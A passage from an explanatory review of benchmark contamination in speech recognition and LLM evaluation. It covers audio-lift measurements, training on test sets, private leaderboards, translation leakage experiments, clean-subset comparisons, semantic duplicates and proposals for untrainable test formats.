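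For the silenced numbers, the team separated the contribution of the audio from that of the words with a measure they call audio lift:

lift = (log P(number given the audio) − log P(number given silence)) / characters in the number

The recogniser receives the surrounding words of the transcript in both cases, so the subtraction removes whatever the recogniser can guess from the text. In the first term, only the number is silent in the recording. Cohere Transcribe's lift was 1.52 nats per character on the original recordings, 0.92 when a clone of a new parliamentary speaker's voice read the sentences, and 0.54 with a stock voice. For a four-digit year, a lift of 1.52 would make the correct year about 440 times as probable, and 0.54 about nine times. The synthetic speech itself probably didn't cause the drop, because Whisper's lift was higher with the stock voice than on the original recordings.

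The types of recogniser support the same conclusion. The team does not class Cohere Transcribe, which reproduced the most errors, or Parakeet as built around an LLM, so text in an LLM's training data cannot easily explain their behaviour.

The team also found where some of the networks store this information. They recorded the internal activity of a recogniser's speech encoder on clips with VoxPopuli speech added and on the same clips with other speech added, then calculated the average difference. Removing this difference from one layer of Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet eliminated 82% to 92% of the reproduced errors. WER rose against the official transcripts and fell against the corrected ones, so these recognisers had scored better on the benchmark partly by reproducing errors in the official transcripts.

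None of this proves that the recognisers trained on the test recordings. VoxPopuli also has a training set with the same kinds of errors, and a recogniser could learn from it that parliamentary transcripts often leave out "Thank you". In the version on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set. But the top six recognisers reproduced slightly fewer errors for these speakers than for the others, 22% against 26%, so the shared voices do not explain the behaviour. Lebryk and colleagues leave the cause open, but mention leaked test data, memorisation and developers using benchmark scores to choose between model versions as possibilities.

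A recogniser that passes these tests can still benefit from text overlap. Comparing voices cancels out the effect of anything it has read, because both voices speak the same words. The recogniser could have read every test sentence and still write "Thank you" when it hears those words. To detect text overlap, researchers would have to keep the voice the same and change the text, as the Frisian study tried to do.

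### When the documentation lists the test set

A transcript sometimes reveals part of the training data. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) cites a report that an earlier version of Whisper wrote "Untertitel von SWISS TXT" ("subtitles by SWISS TXT") when it processed title music from Swiss television. Those words appear in subtitle files but never in the audio, so Whisper very probably trained on Swiss television subtitles. The output does not show whether the training text overlapped with any particular test set.

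Akeret found more direct evidence in a model's documentation. The test has 5,750 recordings of Swiss German dialects, which recognisers must turn into Standard German text. A developer named Michaud adapted Whisper to Swiss German in 2024 and reported a WER of 17.5% on this test, against 28.56% for unmodified Whisper. The model's Hugging Face page lists the test set among the data sets on which the model was "trained and evaluated". Akeret takes this to mean that the model was trained on the test set. That is the most likely reading, but the page does not say which data sets were used for training and which for evaluation.

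To see how much such training could help, Akeret trained Whisper on the test set and then scored it on 200 of the same recordings. Whisper's WER fell from 25.68% to 13.88% with no other Swiss German training data. Phi-4 Multimodal, which uses an LLM, reached 3.9% after the same training. Akeret's best model not trained on the test set had a WER of 25.60% on the full set.

The experiment shows how far training on both the text and the audio of a test can lower WER, but not how much of Michaud's 17.5% came from the test set, because that model had also trained on about 870 hours of other Swiss German data. Two of Akeret's comparisons are also misleading. He says that training on 1,367 hours of uncontaminated data improved WER by only 0.08 points, but he compares a result on the full test with one on the 200 recordings, which are easier. On the full test, the improvement was 2.96 points. He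 also classes as contaminated two systems whose developers tested them on separate parts of their own data collections. Testing a recogniser on the kind of speech it was trained on can make it look better than it would on other kinds, but it is not the same as training on the test sentences.

Reading the documentation takes little effort, and here it revealed a problem that the WER alone would not have shown. However, this check depends entirely on what developers choose to write down.

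### Keeping the test secret instead

When developers will not reveal their training data, test makers can keep their test sets private. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* announced 11 private English test sets from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. They contain almost 30 hours of read and conversational speech in American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. Developers submit a recogniser with its results on the public sets, and the leaderboard's staff check those results and run the private tests.

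The leaderboard publishes averages over groups of sets, such as all conversational or all American ones, but no score for any single set. This makes it harder for developers to improve their results by training on one company's data. The main average also excludes the private sets unless a user switches them on. Wei Chu, a researcher who commented on the announcement, pointed out that both companies sell speech data to ASR developers for training. Hugging Face agreed that this called for caution and gave it as the reason for the default. It has asked the companies not to sell the test recordings, but it accepts that similar data from the same companies could still help a recogniser.

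Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) argue in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, which reports an earlier version of the Hume AI tests, that withheld test sets are necessary, not just desirable. Their company runs its own voice benchmark with held-out data. The results support testing on recordings that the recognisers have never trained on, but such recordings don't have to be secret. The June 2026 parliamentary recordings met that condition because they were new.

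Keeping the recordings secret also does not guarantee that the words are new to an LLM:

| Test material | Could an LLM have read the words? | Could a recogniser have trained on the recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| New Frisian sentences | Very unlikely | No |
| European Parliament, June 2026 | Unlikely | No |
| Audiobooks by volunteers who began recording in 2026 | Yes, because the books are old | No |
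| Leaderboard's private conversations | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Leaderboard's private read speech | Depends on the source of the sentences | Unlikely |

Lebryk and colleagues collected new audiobook recordings to compare with LibriSpeech. These recordings are a good control for voices and recording conditions, but not for text. The same could be true of the leaderboard's read speech. Hugging Face gives the accent, length and style of each set but not the source of its sentences. If the speakers read sentences from public websites, an LLM's training data may include the text even though no recogniser has trained on the recordings.

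Secrecy also makes the scores harder to check. Researchers found the errors in VoxPopuli because anyone can listen to the recordings and compare them with the transcripts. Hugging Face says it took extra care over the private transcripts and built tools to find mismatches, but outsiders cannot verify this. They also cannot calculate a confidence interval, see whether one difficult set determines a ranking, or judge how closely the recordings resemble the speech they need to transcribe.

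A private test does not stay private when the model runs only on its owner's servers, because the tester has to send the recordings to the company. Whether the recordings end up in the next model's training data depends on the company's terms and on whether it follows them.

If the test sentences are also secret, nobody can count how many of them appear in the training text unless the LLM developer or the test's owner shows its text to the other, or to someone both trust. Without that, a developer who wanted to delete the test sentences from its training text could not do so.

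## Do text benchmarks show the same two biases?

Text benchmarks show both biases, and the optimistic one can be much larger than the bias from text-only overlap in speech tests of LLMs. An LLM trained on a test's questions together with their answers can score far above its real ability, whereas training on the answers alone has made little difference in experiments so far. Filtering a written test also changes its difficulty, and in the best-documented case this made an LLM look worse than it was.

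The size of the optimistic bias depends on which parts of the test can appear in the training text. The input of a speech test is a recording, so only the transcript, which is the correct output, can appear there. In a written test, the input can appear there too.

| Test | Input | Correct output | What the training text may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | recording | transcript | the transcript |
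| Exam or programming question | question | answer | question, answer, or both together |
| Reading comprehension | passage and question | answer | often just the passage |
| Translation | sentence | its translation | either sentence, or both together |

Zhang and colleagues cite an extreme case involving GPT-4 and problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. OpenAI reported strong results on these problems and said there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. The sample was small and the newer problems may have been harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to zero.

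### Translation with one side leaked, or both

Translation is a good task for separating these cases because each test item has a source sentence and a correct translation (the target), and either can leak without the other. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained LLMs with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens of mostly English text, 5% of which was translated sentence pairs.

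They first searched this text for their test sentences and dropped every test item with a match covering more than 70% of the tokens on either side, which removed about 10% of the items. This may have changed the difficulty of the test, but it does not affect the comparison, because every model was tested on the same remaining items.

The team then trained contaminated models, each starting from a copy of the clean model saved partway through training. Training continued on the same data in the same order, except that test items replaced fewer than 5% of the examples in a batch. Each contaminated model and the clean model form a pair like the favourable and unfavourable models in speech. Because the two share their early training, chance differences between them should be smaller than between two LLMs trained separately.

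Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the test items as source and target together in the test's format, as the source alone, or as the target alone. They also varied the number of copies (1, 10 or 100) and when in training the copies appeared. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one.

| Inserted text | Effect on BLEU, 1 billion parameters | Effect on BLEU, 8 billion parameters |
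|---|---|---|
| Source and target together | raised by up to about 9 points | raised by up to about 30 points |
| Source only | small and inconsistent | small and inconsistent |
| Target only | small and inconsistent | small and inconsistent |

When the inserted test items included both source and target, the average inflation was 2.5 times as large in the bigger model. Some of the gain could have been real improvement, because the test items are also good examples of translation. To check this, the team scored the models on the following year's test, which they had not inserted into the training text. The models trained on complete pairs gained up to 26 points more on the leaked test than on the new one. For the models trained on one side only, the difference was negligible.

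More copies of the complete pairs increased the inflation on average, but more copies of one side did not. The inflation also depended on when the copies were inserted. In one German-to-English example, inserting 100 copies early in training raised the larger model's BLEU to about 70, but it fell to about 40 over roughly the next 100,000 steps. Spreading the copies evenly through training left the most inflation at the end, and this is also the most realistic case because developers usually shuffle their training text.

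The team also inserted the source and its translation as separate, unlabelled examples, as might happen if a website stores them in different files. One copy of each inflated the score more than the target alone did, but less than a complete pair did. The effect was larger when both appeared in the same batch.

#### What this implies for speech

Target-only contamination most closely resembles having a test transcript in a language model's training text, because the model has read the correct output but nothing in its training text connects that output with the input. Its small effect agrees with the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, in which the LLMs had trained on LibriSpeech's test books and the recognisers' error rates barely changed.

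The effect of overlap could be larger or smaller in translation than in speech recognition. It could be larger because a sentence has many acceptable translations and BLEU favours the wording of the reference, so memorising that wording could raise the score a lot. A recogniser has less to gain, because the audio already rules out most wordings. The effect could be smaller in translation because audio is a much better cue for a memorised sentence. After decoding the first half of a sentence, a recogniser can use its memory to fill in the rest, while a translation model would have to recall an English sentence from a German one that never appeared beside it in training. The translation results therefore make a large effect in LLM-based recognisers less likely but don't rule it out.

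The results are weak evidence about n-gram models, which can gain far more from a single copy. Training a recogniser on the test recordings and their transcripts is the counterpart of training on complete pairs, and it nearly halved Whisper's WER in Akeret's Swiss German experiment.

Kocyigit and colleagues found that contamination helps only if the model has some knowledge of the language. They deliberately included no other training text in Wolof, Yoruba or Achinese, and BLEU stayed below 2 in all three even after they inserted 100 copies of the test items. In the languages the models did know, contamination helped more with translation out of English, where the clean models were weaker, than with translation into English.

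The study's main weakness is that each model size had only one set of starting values and one order of training data. Scores for individual language pairs also varied from one saved checkpoint to the next. This variation could hide a consistent gain of a point or less from target-only contamination.

### Clean subsets and a control system

Developers usually compare the score on the full test with the score on a "clean" subset that leaves out the shared items, instead of training a second LLM. The GPT-3 paper did this in 2020, using shared runs of 13 tokens to find the overlap. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note that the search flagged more than 90% of the items in some benchmarks. A score based on the remaining tenth has a confidence interval about three times as wide as that of the full-test score.

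Many of the flagged items may have given GPT-3 little help. The reading test SQuAD, for example, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a match may mean only that the training text included the passage, not the question or its answer. This is similar to source-only contamination in translation.

Google's developers made the same comparison in 2022 for the translation scores of PaLM, an LLM with 540 billion parameters. Vilar, Freitag and colleagues repeated it with a control in *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022). They searched PaLM's training text for the English, German, French or Chinese target sentences of several tests, and counted a sentence as overlapping if it shared a run of 15 tokens with the training text. Sentences shorter than that had to match completely.

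The older tests with English targets overlapped most with PaLM's training text. About 31% of the French-to-English test from 2014 and 20% of the German-to-English test from 2016 were in that text, compared with 6% and 3% in the opposite directions. English made up 78% of the training text, so English targets were more likely to appear in it. For the 2021 tests, the overlap was about 2% or less.

Vilar and colleagues then scored PaLM and Google Translate on the two older tests. They understood from colleagues that Google Translate's training data did not overlap with these tests. The table shows the BLEU scores.

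| Test | System | Full test | Clean subset | Overlapping sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 2016 | Google Translate | 47.6 | 45.5 | 55.3 |
| | PaLM | 46.1 | 43.5 | 54.9 |
| French to English, 2014 | Google Translate | 43.1 | 42.1 | 44.8 |
| | PaLM | 43.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 |

On the German test, PaLM scored 2.6 points lower without the overlapping sentences. Google Translate scored 2.1 points lower on the same subset, so most of PaLM's drop came from the clean subset being harder rather than from losing the benefit of overlap.

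Google Translate led PaLM by 2.0 points on the clean German subset. If its lead were the same on the full test without any overlap, PaLM would score 2.0 points below Google Translate's 47.6 there, or 45.6. By that estimate, PaLM's actual full-test score of 46.1 is 0.5 points too high, and its clean-subset score of 43.5 is 2.1 points too low. The same calculation for French makes the full-test score 0.7 points too high and the clean-subset score 1.0 point too low, so the clean subset gives the worse estimate in both languages.

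The last column roughly measures how much the overlap itself helped. PaLM was 1.6 points closer to Google Translate on the overlapping sentences than on the clean ones in German, and 1.4 points closer in French. This is a second piece of evidence that reading the output alone has a small effect, here in a far larger LLM. The comparison assumes that the same sentences are hard for both systems, which may not be true of an LLM and a specialised translation system. Vilar and colleagues also assumed that PaLM's training text had few translated pairs, although later work that they cite found that some had been included by accident.

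Adjusting for sentence length would not have corrected for the difference in difficulty. The clean and overlapping German sentences had almost the same average length (23.8 and 23.0 tokens), and the clean French sentences were slightly shorter than the overlapping ones. Vilar and colleagues could not easily explain why the clean sentences were harder. One possible reason in the French test is that some of its French sentences were translated from English. Their English originals are more likely to be online, and translated text may be easier to translate back.

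### What a small change after cleaning can prove

Developers still report comparisons without a control. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 654-million-parameter LLM that Xpeng designed to run on devices such as robots and cars. The researchers checked its training data against eight benchmarks in two ways.

For the pretraining text, they looked for shared runs of five tokens, giving more weight to rare runs than to common ones. This reduces the problem of stock phrases. They then combined the overlap of the question and of the answer:

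contamination score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

The team counted an item as contaminated if its score reached 0.8 or its answer overlap alone reached 0.5, and checked borderline cases by hand. For the later fine-tuning data, they used a network that places texts with similar meanings close together. An LLM and then a person reviewed the closest pairs.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Full test | Cleaned test | Change |
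|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | short Python programs | 45.0 | 47.3 | +2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions | 42.1 | 43.1 | +1.0 |
| MMLU-Redux | exam questions | 60.4 | 61.0 | +0.6 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exam questions | 49.4 | 49.7 | +0.3 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 75.6 | 75.7 | +0.1 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 47.3 | 47.0 | −0.3 |
| BBH | mixed reasoning tasks | 37.6 | 37.0 | −0.6 |
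| GSM8K | school mathematics | 78.6 | 76.9 | −1.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited impact on their results. The table alone cannot establish this, because the change after cleaning mixes the benefit of overlap with any difference in difficulty, as it does in speech. If s is the share of items removed, then

cleaned score − full score = s × (score on the items kept − score on the items removed)

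The paper does not report s, but the equation gives a minimum for it. If both MBPP scores come from the same set of answers, the removed items must make up at least 2.3/47.3, or about 5%, of the test, since the model cannot score below zero on them. By the same reasoning, at least 7% of GSM8K was contaminated, since the model cannot score above 100% on the removed items.

If the score rises after cleaning, the model did worse on the contaminated items than on the rest, so they were probably harder. The contamination may still have inflated the full score. Suppose the team removed 10% of MBPP. The model would then have solved about 24% of the removed problems. If it would have solved only 10% of them without any overlap, its score on the full test would have been 43.6%. The reported 45.0% would be 1.4 points too high, and cleaning would have increased the error to 3.7 points.

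Publishing s would make a small change more informative. If the team had removed 5% of the items, overlap on those items could have raised the full score by at most 5 points, even if the model had solved all of them only because of the overlap. Scores for a second model that had no access to the removed items would narrow this range further, as Google Translate's scores did for PaLM. Such a model is hard to find for popular benchmarks because other developers collect training text from the same public websites.

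### Similar material that matching misses

These calculations assume that the search found every item that helped the model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that share a test item's task but not its wording. In one example, an MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a training document that shares almost no text with the problem contains a different program that does the same job.

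The team studied Olmo 3, an LLM whose training data is public. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a network to pick out the training examples most similar to each test item, and an LLM to judge whether those examples were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the Codeforces problems in their test.

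They then checked how many of these pairs the usual filters would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 13 tokens (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The prevalence figures may be too high. In a hand-checked sample, the judge wrongly labeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. A second LLM rechecked the flagged pairs, but each problem had hundreds of candidates, so a few remaining mistakes could still make a problem without duplicates appear to have one. These mistakes matter more for Codeforces than for MBPP, where about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

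The definition is also broad. Any large collection of Python code will contain programs that flatten a nested list. Deleting all of them would handicap the LLM on ordinary programming tasks, much as deleting stock phrases handicaps a speech recogniser.

#### Gains on questions that did not leak

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates by splitting each benchmark in half and training Olmo 3 further on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked answers from another LLM. They then tested the model on both halves.

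| Benchmark | Trained on | Accuracy before | Accuracy, leaked half | Accuracy, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| | semantic duplicates, newly generated | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP | exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| | semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, scores rose as much on the half that had not leaked as on the half that had. Filtering out the leaked half would therefore lower the score only from about 87.6% to 87.3%. A developer who did this might conclude that contamination had hardly mattered, although training on the leaked half had raised the score by 21 points.

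Whether those 21 points are a bias depends on what the test is meant to estimate. The improvement is real if the LLM will only face puzzles like MuSR's, but most of it may be misleading if the test is meant to measure reasoning in general, since accuracy on another set of mystery stories stayed flat. The flat accuracy is weak evidence, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those stories both before and after. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least some of what the LLM learned was useful elsewhere. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

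The team also tested a lower level of contamination by mixing 500 MuSR duplicates into 10,000 training examples, four for each of 125 leaked puzzles. Four per puzzle matched the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. For three LLMs, the contaminated model's final accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points above that of a model trained on clean examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes through the data. The number of duplicates per puzzle was realistic, but Olmo 3's own training data contained no MuSR duplicates.

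Semantic duplicates should matter less in speech recognition, where a paraphrase in the training text helps only with the names and phrases it shares with the test sentence. The closer parallel to semantic duplicates in text benchmarks is other text from the test sentences' source, which exact matching also fails to remove.

#### When the format is in the training data

A test's format can also leak into training data. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a Tamil LLM that can call tools such as a calculator. On a test of 25 requests, the model chose the expected tool every time and filled in the exact arguments 16 times. But its training data included the tools' schemas, the formal descriptions of what each tool does and what input it takes. The team had also used the same 25 requests to choose which version of the model to release. The perfect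 score on tool choice is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would choose among unfamiliar tools.

Kumaresan and colleagues disclose both problems, and they used a separate test for conversation. A native speaker wrote 100 prompts after the team had fixed the training data, and the team chose which model to test before generating any answers. This is the text equivalent of testing a speech recogniser on newly written sentences. An LLM judge preferred the new model's answers to the previous version's by a net 30 percentage points (95% interval 14.5 to 45).

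### Publishing a test that models cannot train on

Some test makers also try to keep a published test out of training data by inserting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove files containing the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that many tests take their material from older sources, which carry no such string. Speech tests would usually have this problem, because a canary string in LibriSpeech's files would not mark the Project Gutenberg books its sentences come from.

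Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the questions in a form that an LLM can answer but not learn from. When a Transformer, the kind of network behind most LLMs, processes a question, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token in each layer. It can write an answer using these numbers and one further internal state for the last token, without the question's text. Standard training, however, requires the text, because the network learns by predicting each token from those before it. The test maker would therefore publish the numbers in place of the question, along with the answer in plain text.

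The numbers are specific to one LLM, so researchers would need a mathematical mapping between the two networks to convert them for another. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers connected parts of different networks with little loss of performance, but they expect conversion errors to build up over long answers. An LLM might then score badly because it couldn't answer the question or because it received a distorted version of it.

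The other costs are considerable:

- The files are large. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the keys and values for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes. Heavy compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes, at the price of a small loss in performance.
- Nobody can read the questions, so outsiders cannot find mistakes in them as they did in VoxPopuli's transcripts. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking that LLMs score about the same on the published form as on the original text, which would not reveal a badly written question.
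- Attackers can sometimes reconstruct the text from the numbers, although this is harder with the designs that many recent LLMs use. An easier attack might be to load the numbers into the LLM they came from and ask it to repeat the question.
- The method does not work for networks other than Transformers, and it suits neither conversations nor tasks in which the model's actions change what happens next.

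It would also do little for speech. Al-Lawati and colleagues leave the answers readable because a model that has not seen the question cannot connect an answer with it. The target-only results in translation support that reasoning for LLMs. In a speech test, though, the answer is the transcript, and a 5-gram model can use that text to avoid errors.
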